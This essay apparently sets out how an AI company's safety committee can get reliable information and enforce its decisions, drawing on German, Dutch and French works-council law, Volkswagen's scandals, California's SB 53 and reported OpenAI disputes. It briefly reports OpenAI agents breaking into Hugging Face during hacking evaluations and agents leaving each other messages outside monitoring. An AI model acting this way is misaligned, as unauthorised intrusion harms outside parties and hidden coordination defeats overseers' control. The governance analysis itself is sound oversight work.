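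Some failures do not appear in an incident log. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. For about eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on chats with contractors. Until somebody noticed, there would have been no incident to record, so an auditor sampling incidents would have seen nothing missing. The auditor could probably have found the gap by comparing the number of chats with the number of times the filters ran.

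## What staff can tell the committee

Auditors compare management's account with the company's records. A safety committee can also compare it with what employees say, because employees often notice a problem before anyone records it. In codetermined companies, people who hold two posts make this comparison possible.

### Employees as carriers of information

The chair of the works council at a large German company usually sits on the company's supervisory board too. If management tells the board that a new production line is on schedule, the chair may have heard that morning that the line has stopped four times this week, and can ask about it. Reading the board papers also gives the chair a better idea of what the works council should ask for, though confidentiality rules forbid the chair from repeating board secrets to the council.

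Some shareholder representatives apparently need employees' help to understand the workplace. A French employee board member quoted by EPI said that shareholder representatives "live in their bubble" and were often surprised by things workers would find very basic. A Finnish member thought managers wanted to talk because the managers felt cut off from the staff. Gold (2011) concluded from interviews with 20 unionised board members in 13 countries that these members get companies to consider the views of organised labour at an early stage. But the group is small, and its members were partly judging their own usefulness.

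A board seat does not guarantee contact with the staff who know what is happening, and that contact is quite often missing. According to EPI, many of the board members in a related set of interviews had little or no contact with shop-floor representatives or unions, so they had few reports to pass on.

EPI also cites a Swedish survey in which over 90% of directors said employee members had a large impact on decisions about working conditions, although the same members were nearly silent on strategy. This is fairly encouraging for a safety committee because the questions it needs staff to answer, such as whether an alert worked or a test was contained, are closer to daily work than to strategy.

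In *Does Good Corporate Governance Include Employee Representation?* (2006), Fauver and Fuerst compared 786 German companies using 2003 data. Companies with moderate employee representation on the board had higher market values, and the difference was greatest in industries that need a lot of coordination and shared knowledge. They took this as a sign that employees bring useful operational knowledge to the board.

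But the employees' share of seats depends mainly on company size, so a comparison across companies can confuse the effect of representation with the effect of size. In *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004), Gorton and Schmid found that companies with equal representation traded at a 31% discount to those where employees held a third of the seats. The two results are compatible if a few employee members bring most of the information and further seats mainly add bargaining power. Market value is also an indirect measure of whether a board heard bad news in time.

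### How Volkswagen's management bought a works council leader

A company can bribe the people who pass on information. Klaus Volkert led Volkswagen's works council from 1990 and also sat on the company's supervisory board. In 2005 it emerged that Volkswagen had been paying him secretly. Peter Hartz, the management board member for personnel, had approved almost €2 million in special bonuses for him over about ten years. Volkswagen also paid for works councillors' pleasure trips and prostitutes, and a manager in Hartz's department settled the bills with little documentation.

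In January 2007, a court in Braunschweig gave Hartz a two-year suspended prison sentence and fined him €576,000. A year later, it sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison. The verdicts concerned the money and did not establish which decisions Volkert would have made differently without it. But a representative whom management secretly pays has a reason to keep an awkward complaint from the board, and the employee who made the complaint cannot tell why nothing happened.

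The Works Constitution Act forbids employers to favour or disadvantage works councillors, and makes both a crime. But prosecutors can act only at the request of parties such as the works council, the employer or a union, and an employer and councillor who have arranged a secret payment are unlikely to ask them to.

An AI company could legally influence its staff, because many of them own its shares. If an employee holds shares worth $2 million and a delayed release would cut the share price by 5%, a warning that causes the delay would cost that employee $100,000. A committee should therefore have several staff contacts in different teams. It should also approve any extra pay for serving as a contact, and management should have to tell the committee if it raises or cuts a contact's bonus.

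### What Volkswagen's board knew of the diesel fraud

From 2006, Volkswagen engineers developed software that recognised an emissions test and made a diesel car run cleanly only while the test lasted. The company installed the software in about 11 million cars. Employee representatives held 10 of the 20 seats on the supervisory board, and one of them, the former union leader Berthold Huber, was its acting chair from April 2015.

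There is no public proof that the full board knew of the fraud before September 2015. Volkswagen admitted to American regulators on 3 September that it had used the software, and they announced it on 18 September. Olaf Lies, a board member from the state government of Lower Saxony, told the BBC that he found out only shortly before the media did. The company therefore seems to have told a regulator before it told its own board. A duty to copy such reports to the board would have given members about two weeks' notice of the announcement, though the fraud was already nine years old.

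Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired the board until April 2015, gave a different account. German media reported in 2017 that he told prosecutors he had warned several leading board members early in 2015, including Huber and Bernd Osterloh, Volkert's successor as head of the works council. Those he named denied it. If Piëch was right, a small group kept the news from the other members, even though it included employee representatives.

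Some of the staff had known for years. According to the facts Volkswagen accepted in its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, engineers objected to the software in 2006 to a supervisor, who decided to go ahead and told them not to get caught. Nothing published shows that the engineers also told the works council. If they did not, one reason may be that the council usually dealt with jobs, pay and plants. They may also have feared for their colleagues or their own legal position.

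Volkswagen already had outside lawyers serving as ombudsmen, appointed after the bribery affair to receive confidential reports, mainly of corruption. In November 2015 it also promised that staff covered by collective agreements would not face dismissal or claims for damages if they came forward by the end of the month, and about 50 did. This suggests that protection matters, although the fraud was public by then and speaking up was easier than it would have been in 2006.

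In *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2015), Elson, Ferrere and Goossen partly blame codetermination for the diesel emissions fraud, because employee representatives care about jobs and may be weak monitors of management. The motive is plausible, since lower diesel sales would have threatened jobs. But the shareholders' representatives apparently found nothing either, and American companies with no employee representatives on their boards have also had large frauds. The case is better evidence that employee seats are not enough to expose fraud than that they do harm.

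### California's anonymous channel

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to have a channel for safety warnings. The duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

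The company must let employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents report anonymously inside the company if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or that it has violated the Act. It must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it does not share a report with any officer or director whom that report accuses of wrongdoing.

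At OpenAI, this reporting duty also strengthens paragraph 10 of the California memorandum, because the chair of the Safety and Security Committee is entitled to the quarterly report once the company's board receives it.

However, the channel has a narrow scope. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who saw AI agents leaving each other messages in May 2026 might not have connected them with a risk on that scale. The other ground, a violation of the Act, may be easier to meet because the Act requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies, but only a breach of the published framework or of another duty in the Act would count. Contractors and engineers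 outside the safety teams may have no right to use the channel.

The timing is also loose, since "at least once each quarter" would allow a company to report on 1 April and not again until 30 September, 182 days later. Officers receive the reports along with directors, so an employee whose wording or subject identifies them has little anonymity.

### The warnings at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. In emails seen by the newspaper, the employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus,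 2026) quotes the opening of the Times article.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to a Chinese summary of the article by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

The emails are better evidence than recollections would be, but the claim that nothing changed rests on the two employees' word. Executives at a company of this size also receive many warnings, and a newspaper naturally looks for those that came true. Still, the emails weaken the explanation that OpenAI's leaders did not know enough. The leaders may not have known about the agents' message board, but some of them had heard that monitoring was poor.

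SB 53's quarterly report to the directors would not have included these emails, because it covers what employees submit through the anonymous process and the two employees wrote to executives directly. A director who asked the chief executive might not have learned of the problem either. According to 杨's summary, employees said that the company's president and its head of information security made many daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved.

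To close this gap, the company should send the committee any written safety warning that an executive rejects or leaves unanswered for a week, along with any reply. Executives could still go ahead with a test, but they would have to explain their decision to committee members who do not share their deadline. This rule would also have covered the Volkswagen engineers' objection, if they had put it in writing.

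### Three dismissals

Within days of the article, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. A week later, the employees replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies.

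| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Conduct in dispute | Employee's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR | How he communicated with METR, which he says was the reason OpenAI gave him orally | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led a programme on safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe) | Access to an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, asked for its removal, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident |
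| Mikita Balesni | Studied misaligned behaviour and how to monitor models' reasoning | Contacts outside the company on keeping models possible to monitor | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details, and discussed the work with board members and top executives |

All three denied having leaked details of a new model's design to the news site The Information. They also wrote that they had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but that nobody at the company had raised this with them.

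OpenAI rejected their version. In a statement quoted in KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*, it said that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. It has not published its evidence.

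Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, since details could expose its systems or the employees' private affairs. Both accounts may be partly true, because people can break an information rule while doing useful safety work. The committee could judge, since it can read the evidence in confidence. Some directors may already know whether Balesni discussed his work with board members, as he says he did.

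The law probably offers the three little help. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes him as adding that disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not have such protection. His concern is reasonable, since an employee could otherwise hand a company's secrets to any group that works on safety. But it makes a protected route to the committee more important, and SB 53 does not clearly provide one:

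| Whom the employee tells | Protection under SB 53, if the report meets its conditions | When directors must hear |
|---|---|---|
| An executive with authority over the employee | Yes | No duty to tell them |
| The company's anonymous channel | Yes | In the next quarterly report |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes | No duty to tell them |
| A director of another legal entity, such as OpenAI's foundation | Unclear | At once, if the employee goes directly to the committee |
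| An outside evaluator or a journalist | No | No duty to tell them |

Even if OpenAI had good grounds, unexplained dismissals can silence other employees. Suppose, using invented figures, that eight employees know of a problem and each has a 25% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. If fear lowers each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 34%. In practice, employees watch each other, so silence may spread faster than the formula implies.

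### Designing the committee's own channel

Reports made through the committee's channel should go to someone who works for the committee, such as its secretary or an outside lawyer. If management receives them first, it can delay or summarise them, which defeats the purpose of having another source. The recipient should give management the facts of anything urgent the same day, without naming the person who reported it, so that a flaw does not go unfixed while directors discuss it. Every employee and contractor should be able to use the channel, and they should need only a safety concern to do so, not an estimate of deaths or damage.

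A reporting channel works only if somebody uses it, so the committee should also question staff itself. Its charter can name roles in which staff may answer without asking permission, such as engineers who run evaluations and people who respond to alerts. Managers should not attend these conversations. If the committee interviews a few randomly chosen people before every meeting, nobody can infer from an interview that somebody has complained.

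The committee's chance of hearing about a problem depends heavily on which group it interviews. Suppose ten of the 200 people who work on models at a company know about a problem and would mention it if asked about anything unusual. If the committee interviews five of the 200 at random, it has a 23% chance of reaching at least one of the ten. If all ten are among the 30 people who handle tests and alerts, and the committee picks its five at random from those 30, the chance is 89%.

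The company should put the protection in writing before anyone needs it. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was developing its policies while the investigation was under way, and they ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. The charter should say that employees may tell the committee everything, and specify what they may tell approved evaluators. Employment contracts should include the same terms, so that staff can enforce them where the statute is unclear.

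An AI company could give the named staff, and anyone who has used the channel in the past year, a weaker version of a German works councillor's protection against dismissal. The company would send the committee its reasons and evidence five days before dismissing any of them, and the committee could have an outside lawyer review both. If the company suspects a leak, it could cut off the employee's access at once and keep paying them during the review. For anonymous reporters, the lawyer who runs the channel would have to check the name, so that the company does not learn it.

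Some reports will be wrong, and a few will be malicious. An employee may misread a log, resent a manager or want a rival project to fail. The report form should therefore ask what the person saw, when, and which record would confirm it, and keep opinions separate. Anonymous reporters need a mailbox where the committee can send them questions. The committee should secure the records first, then give anyone accused by name a chance to answer before it reaches a conclusion.

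Staff should be penalized for reports they know to be false but not for honest mistakes, because few people are certain when they first notice a problem. The committee should decide whether a report was knowingly false, because management could use that power to threaten anyone whose warning turned out to be mistaken. The committee should not stop a release on an anonymous report alone. It should use the report to choose which log to open or whom to question next, so a false report wastes a few hours of work at most.

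## Penalties, suspensions and vetoes

An auditor or employee may reveal that management has withheld a document, but that alone does not make management hand it over. European labour law can fine the company, let a court suspend management's decision, or prevent the decision from taking effect until the works council consents. Most countries rely on fines, which seem to be the weakest of the three.

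### Fines

A German employer that informs its works council or economic committee late, incompletely or falsely risks a fine of up to €10,000 under section 121 of the Works Constitution Act. The fine applies only to listed duties, including those on planned technology and plant closures, and not to the council's general right to information in section 80. Public figures on how often authorities impose the fine are hard to find.

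For gross breaches, the council can also ask a labour court to order the employer to comply. If the employer defies a final order, the court can fine it for each breach, but again by no more than €10,000, according to the text of the Act in *§ 23 Abs. 3 BetrVG* from DGB Rechtsschutz, the German unions' legal service. The cap does not depend on the size of the company.

The European Commission found that fines for breaching the rules on European Works Councils (EWCs) mostly range from €5,000 to €10,000, with maximums of €15,000 in Germany and €187,500 in Spain. A few countries allow much larger fines under criminal law, up to €800,000 in Belgium, but had never applied them to an EWC case.

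Britain's first fine under its 2004 information and consultation rules took 16 months. In March 2006, enough employees of the publisher Macmillan asked for negotiations on an information and consultation agreement, but the company failed to arrange a ballot for their representatives. This was Macmillan's third breach of the rules, according to *Failure to inform and consult* (Barnett, 2007). The Central Arbitration Committee upheld the union's complaint and ordered a ballot, but it could not impose a fine, so the union had to go to the Employment Appeal Tribunal. In July 2007 the tribunal fined the company £55,000 of a possible £75,000.

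Eurofound later counted only five successful complaints of this type, three of which led to a penalty. When the Employment Appeal Tribunal had to set a penalty in a case about the telecoms company Verizon's EWC, it found no earlier EWC case to guide it on the amount. The British rules cap such a fine at £100,000. The tribunal must consider how serious the failure was, how long it lasted, the reason for it and how many employees it affected, but the rules don't mention the company's turnover.

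The 2025 revision of the EWC directive is meant to correct this. It requires effective, dissuasive and proportionate penalties. Member states must consider the gravity, duration and consequences of a breach and whether it was deliberate. For fines, they must also consider the company's turnover or a similarly dissuasive factor. But the directive sets no minimum amount, so a country could raise its maximum fine and its courts could still impose fines of €10,000.

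A higher maximum penalty also matters little if nobody sues. The Commission counted 160 court cases about EWCs between 1995 and early 2023, fewer than six a year for about 1,000 councils and similar bodies. In the 2018 survey of EWC members, 15.7% reported a serious conflict with management over the previous three years, and only 16% of those conflicts went to court. When researchers asked representatives why they had not sued, 28% mentioned the risk to mutual trust, 25% the uncertain outcome, 20% the length of proceedings and only about 16% weak remedies. Employers' associations take the small number of cases as a sign that most EWCs work well, which may also be part of the reason.

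### Criminal penalties and works council elections

Under section 119 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, anyone who obstructs a works council election, or influences it by threats or promises, can go to prison for up to a year. If this penalty deterred employers, obstruction should be rare.

Behrens and Dribbusch, of the union-linked institute WSI, surveyed paid union officials in 2012 and 2015 and found that employers disrupted about one in six attempts to set up a works council, most often by intimidating the candidates. Obstruction was as common in manufacturing, where German codetermination is strongest, as in private services, and was concentrated in medium-sized companies run by their owners. The foundation's more recent figure is over one in five attempts, so there is no sign that the problem is shrinking.

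Union officials probably hear more about elections that go wrong than about those that go smoothly. *Umkämpfte Mitbestimmung* (Behrens and Dribbusch 2020) reports a third survey, completed in 2019, in which about half of the local union organisations knew of no interference. The surveys also cannot show how much obstruction there would be without section 119, but they do show that a lot still occurs even though the section allows prison sentences for it.

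One likely reason is that prosecutors need a request here, as in cases of secret payments to works councillors. When employees are trying to elect their first council, the election committee or a union has to make the request because no council exists yet. Candidates who fear for their jobs may prefer to give up. Enforcing a safety committee's charter should therefore not depend on a member formally accusing the chief executive.

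### Comparing a fine with a suspension

Suppose an AI company would have to delay a release by a week, at a cost of €2 million, if its safety committee saw a certain report. With a 50% chance of detection and a €10,000 fine, hiding the report would cost the company €5,000 on average, leaving it €1,995,000 ahead. Even if detection were certain, the company would be €1,990,000 ahead. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to be €4 million to remove the gain.

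If detection instead leads to a four-week suspension at the same weekly cost, the company loses €8 million when it is caught. That averages €4 million given the chance of detection, so hiding the report leaves the company €2 million worse off on average.

| Chance of detection | Average result of hiding the report, with a €10,000 fine | Average result, with a four-week suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gain of €1,999,000 | Gain of €1,200,000 |
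| 25% | Gain of €1,997,500 | Neither gain nor loss |
| 50% | Gain of €1,995,000 | Loss of €2,000,000 |
| 90% | Gain of €1,991,000 | Loss of €5,200,000 |

The penalty from a suspension also rises in proportion to the gain from avoiding a delay. If a week were worth €200 million, hiding the report would still become unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeded 25%. In general, hiding a report to avoid a delay of *d* weeks is profitable only if the chance of detection is below *d*/*s*, where *s* is the length of the suspension in weeks. Lawmakers would have to keep raising a fixed fine to get the same effect.

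These figures leave out bad publicity, which may deter a large company more than a €10,000 penalty. They also hold only if there is still something to suspend. If the company has already published the model's weights, a suspension cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. If detection takes a year, the company may have replaced the model by then and lose little by withdrawing it.

### How Dutch works councils use the courts

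Under the Dutch *Works Councils Act*, in the Social and Economic Council's (SER) English version (2024), an employer must ask the works council for advice on major decisions while the advice can still significantly affect them. If the employer decides against the advice, it must suspend the decision for a month unless the council waives the delay. During that month the council can appeal to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised section of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal.

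The council can also appeal if new facts emerge that might have changed its advice. An employer that gets a favourable opinion by omitting facts therefore risks losing its benefit. A safety committee's charter could copy this rule and let the committee reopen any approval it gave on incomplete papers.

If the council wins, the court can order the employer to withdraw all or part of the decision, reverse some of its consequences or stop carrying it out. The court can also impose provisional measures before it has heard the whole case. But its orders may not infringe rights that third parties have acquired in the meantime, so a signed sale to an outside buyer may survive.

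Dutch works councils rarely win in court. *Enterprise Chamber case law on the right of prior advice* (2025), an article by the Dutch law firm Houthoff, reports that works councils filed 18 cases in 2024. The Enterprise Chamber decided six and found for the works council in one. In that case, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had decided to phase out research on monkeys against its council's advice. The court found that the academy had given no reasons specific enough to assess, and told it to decide again. The academy could reach the same decision with better reasons, much as Renault could close Vilvoorde once it had held the missing meetings.

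Works councils withdrew 11 of the 18 cases, most before the hearing. Jagodziński (2022) gives a similar figure, 73%, for Dutch cases about advice. Houthoff explains that councils often file to put pressure on negotiations and withdraw when they reach an agreement. Companies also want to avoid a public hearing. Some councils file only because the one-month deadline is about to pass, so not every withdrawal is a success. Still, the number of judgments understates the effect of the right.

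The threat can work even when the employer has already broken the rules. The software company Micro Focus involved its works council too late in a round of dismissals. It then paused its talks with the affected staff, held several meetings with the council and changed the terms at the council's request. According to Ploum's *Informing the works council during the consultation process*, the court accepted that this had repaired the mistake.

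The courts are too slow for most AI decisions. The Enterprise Chamber took 150 days on average to decide a works council case in 2024, partly because some parties paused their cases to negotiate. A committee seeking a ruling on whether a test can restart would need the test to stay stopped until the court decided.

### French courts and AI tools

French works councils have used suspension against AI, but so far only against tools that companies give their own staff. The first ruling came from a court in Nanterre. In January 2024 a company told its works council that it planned to introduce several AI applications. The council repeatedly asked for a consultation, the company refused, and the council sued in June. The company opened a consultation in September but was already using the applications, so in November the council asked the court to suspend them.

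The company argued that it was only testing the tools. In February 2025 the judge rejected this, describing the pilot phase as a first implementation, and suspended the tools until the consultation closed (CMS, *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*). CMS, a law firm, also covers later cases in *Intelligence artificielle*, *Déploiement de l’IA* and *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*. Another firm, Flichy Grangé, describes the May 2026 appeal ruling in *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026).

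| Court and date | AI tools | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 2025 | Several applications in a pilot phase | Suspended them until the consultation closed |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI at a press group | Suspended them until the consultation closed |
| Paris, September 2025 | A new version of a staff chatbot and a generative AI platform at France Télévisions | Allowed the chatbot but suspended the rollout of the platform |
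| Nanterre, January 2026 | Two programs for managing employees' skills | Required a consultation |
| Paris, February 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot 365 | Required no consultation |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | General AI tools and an editorial assistant at a media company | Suspended them until the consultation closed |

Works councils won at least something in five of these six rulings, a much better record than in the Netherlands. French judges mostly had to decide whether the company should have consulted the council at all, and it is easier to prove a duty to consult than to prove that a decision was unreasonable. According to the court's text in the Nanterre case of January 2026, CS Group France paused its rollout before the judge had ruled (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, 2026).

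The 2025 ruling on pilot programs is the most useful for AI safety. An AI company could describe the internal deployment of a new model as an extended test and argue that the committee has nothing to approve yet. The Nanterre judge looked at how the tools were being used and ignored what the company called them. A charter can do the same by counting a model as deployed once anyone outside the evaluation team uses it for real work.

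Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor at CMS, criticised the Paris ruling of September 2025 for relying on a mere suspicion that the platform would affect staff. About 800 employees had already been using it for months, which he thought was long enough to identify actual effects. He also argued that a suspension makes sense only if the company can still take the council's opinion into account. Likewise, a safety committee should suspend a test only if its opinion could still change how the company runs it, and should use other means to punish a delay that it can no longer repair.

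### Approval rights

In Germany, the works council's right to approve certain measures gives employers much of the incentive to comply that the fines fail to provide. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires the council's agreement before the employer introduces technology that can monitor employees, as many AI tools can. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a council that lacks information about such a tool can go to court for the information. If the employer introduces the tool without agreement, the council can seek an injunction against its use, and a court may find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on it.

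An employer that needs the works council's consent to introduce a tool has a practical reason to explain it, because the council is unlikely to agree to something it has not seen. Neither side can hold out forever, since a decision by the conciliation committee can replace the council's consent. These rights may change, because the governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI.

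German courts are less willing to suspend decisions that need only consultation, such as plant closures. In a Bavarian case, Landesarbeitsgericht (2024), an employer cited the compensation it would owe dismissed workers and the €10,000 fine under section 121 as reasons not to grant an injunction that could have stopped its plans.

Dutch works councils must also approve certain decisions, such as rules on working hours, staff monitoring and the handling of whistleblowers' reports. A decision made without the council's consent or a court's permission is invalid only if the council objects in writing within a month. The month starts when the employer announces the decision or, if it doesn't, when the council discovers that the employer is applying it.

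Section 111(4) of the Stock Corporation Act requires a list of transactions that need the supervisory board's consent. Management usually withdraws a proposal that is likely to fail, so few refusals appear in the record. If management signs a contract with an outsider without consent, for example to buy a factory, the contract is generally still valid, although the managers have breached their duty and may have to pay damages or lose their jobs. An AI safety committee faces the same problem when a training run has already started without its consent, which is another reason to enforce the gate in software.

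After Renault closed its Vilvoorde plant, the European Commission proposed letting courts annul the effects on employment of decisions taken without consultation, but the member states and the European Parliament dropped this from the 2002 directive on information and consultation. Donaghey, Carley and colleagues (2013), in *National practices of information and consultation in Europe*, found that companies were more likely to consult actively in countries with established rights and significant sanctions. Those countries also have older traditions of consultation, so the sanctions may not be the cause. In the study's 12 company cases, the quality of consultation depended mostly on how committed management was.

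### Why a stronger committee may hear less

Sanctions could also worsen the information a committee receives. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, model a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive, who knows more about the company than the directors do and wants to stay in control. Sharing information gets the chief executive better advice, but it also helps the directors interfere. Since an independent board interferes more, the chief executive may tell it less, and shareholders can be better off with a friendlier board because it is told more.

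A simplified version with invented figures shows the trade-off. Suppose the board's advice on a project is worth €1 million to the chief executive, and being overruled would cost €4 million. The chief executive will share the information only if the chance of being overruled is below 25%. A board that overrules management half the time will be told nothing, so it cannot give good advice.

The argument is strongest if the chief executive can choose what to share, the directors cannot check whether anything is missing, and there is no penalty for withholding information. It fits some of the evidence. The members of one European Works Council's select committee kept quiet about plans because they feared that management would otherwise stop informing them, and German managers may like codetermination partly because it takes little power from them.

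A gate changes the calculation because the project cannot go ahead without the papers. If hiding them causes a week's delay that costs €2 million, the chief executive loses that money as well as the advice. The chief executive will therefore share the papers as long as the chance of being overruled is below (1 + 2)/4, or 75%. If the delay is two weeks, sharing them is better even if the board is certain to object.

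This works only for papers that the committee knows it should receive. If management sends a report that looks complete but leaves out an engineer's doubts, the gate opens and the threshold returns to 25%. The model therefore remains a serious warning about informal information, such as early worries, rejected ideas and guesses about what a test failed to measure. Automatic logs and staff interviews can supply some of this information without the chief executive's cooperation.

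Management can also avoid producing unfavorable information. If a bad score might close the gate, management may run an easier test or none at all. The gate's rules should therefore list the evaluations that must be run before it opens, and the committee should be able to add to that list.

Adams and Ferreira also consider systems with two boards, which can separate monitoring from advice. An AI company could let managers discuss half-formed ideas with outside advisers who have no power to block decisions. But these advisers should have to report incidents to the committee, because otherwise the company would have another group of people who could know about incidents without telling it.

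The chair of OpenAI's committee testified that management had not resisted its two formal delays, which is mildly reassuring, but he could not have testified about information that never reached him.

### Powers short of stopping a release

OpenAI's committee can halt a release, which is a strong sanction if management wants to release the model. But it is a blunt one, and managers know that directors will hesitate to stop a product worth hundreds of millions over a missing appendix.

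A committee should therefore also have smaller powers, like the Dutch court's power to withdraw part of a decision. It could stop one test, limit a model to the evaluation team, or allow a release to 1,000 customers while management finishes the papers. A sanction that costs the company €50,000 a day is more credible than one that costs €5 million, because directors will use it.

Outside enforcers have more power but usually act late. On 3 August 2026, the attorneys general of 15 American states wrote to OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face. They asked it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop its internal hacking evaluations until it could show that it ran them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The letter came 27 days after the evaluations resumed, relied on public reports, and could not by itself force OpenAI to stop.

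The demand to preserve records may help the committee more than the demand to stop. It covers records of earlier incidents, agents' notes to each other, and complaints about missing safeguards, and includes a warning that destroying them could lead to court sanctions. The committee can ask for a copy of everything the company preserves in response. Management would find it hard to claim that it doesn't know which documents are relevant, because the demand describes them.

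California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. This is far more than any fine a German works council could expect to see imposed, but less than the cost of the week's delay in the example above. The fines apply if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes certain false statements, fails to report a critical incident or doesn't follow its own published safety framework. Withholding a report from a safety committee is not one of the listed violations.

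A company could bring the committee's information right under the last of these grounds by writing it into its published framework. A breach would then probably expose the company to a fine. The company would also have to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, so it could not quietly weaken the right. Management may resist for this reason, and a committee with some say over the framework should insist that the right be included.

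### When the papers are missing on the day

Two days before a meeting, the committee's secretary should check the papers against the charter's list and ask the named owner for any missing document. This settles most cases, because the document has usually just been forgotten. If a required document is still missing at the meeting, the committee should not vote on the item. In particular, it should not approve an item "subject to receipt" of a report, because once management has approval, it has no further reason to send the report quickly.

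| What has happened | What the committee does |
|---|---|
| The report exists but nobody has sent it | Calls its owner into the meeting, gets the report and restarts the waiting period |
| The company never ran the evaluation | Refuses approval until it has, or limits the model's use in the meantime |
| Management says the report is secret | Sends the dispute to the neutral person and keeps the gate closed |
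| The company has already gone ahead | Orders a stop if one is still useful, demands the full file and tells the whole board |
| Waiting would itself be dangerous | Allows the repair or shutdown at once and reviews the papers afterwards |

The charter should require the software to stay locked automatically until every document arrives, so that nobody has to accuse a colleague of concealment. Representatives who fear damaging their relationship with management often don't sue, and directors who meet the chief executive every month may have the same fear. With an automatic lock, the secretary only has to point out which document is missing.

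Management might still override the lock. The committee then needs legal funding that management cannot cut off, and a right, under the charter or a contract, that its members can enforce themselves. *Works Councils in Germany and the Netherlands Compared* (van den Berg, Grift and colleagues, 2019) found that 37% of Dutch works councils never took legal advice, although they have one of the strongest rights of appeal in Europe. A safety committee should choose its lawyer before the first dispute and agree on who may call the lawyer at night.
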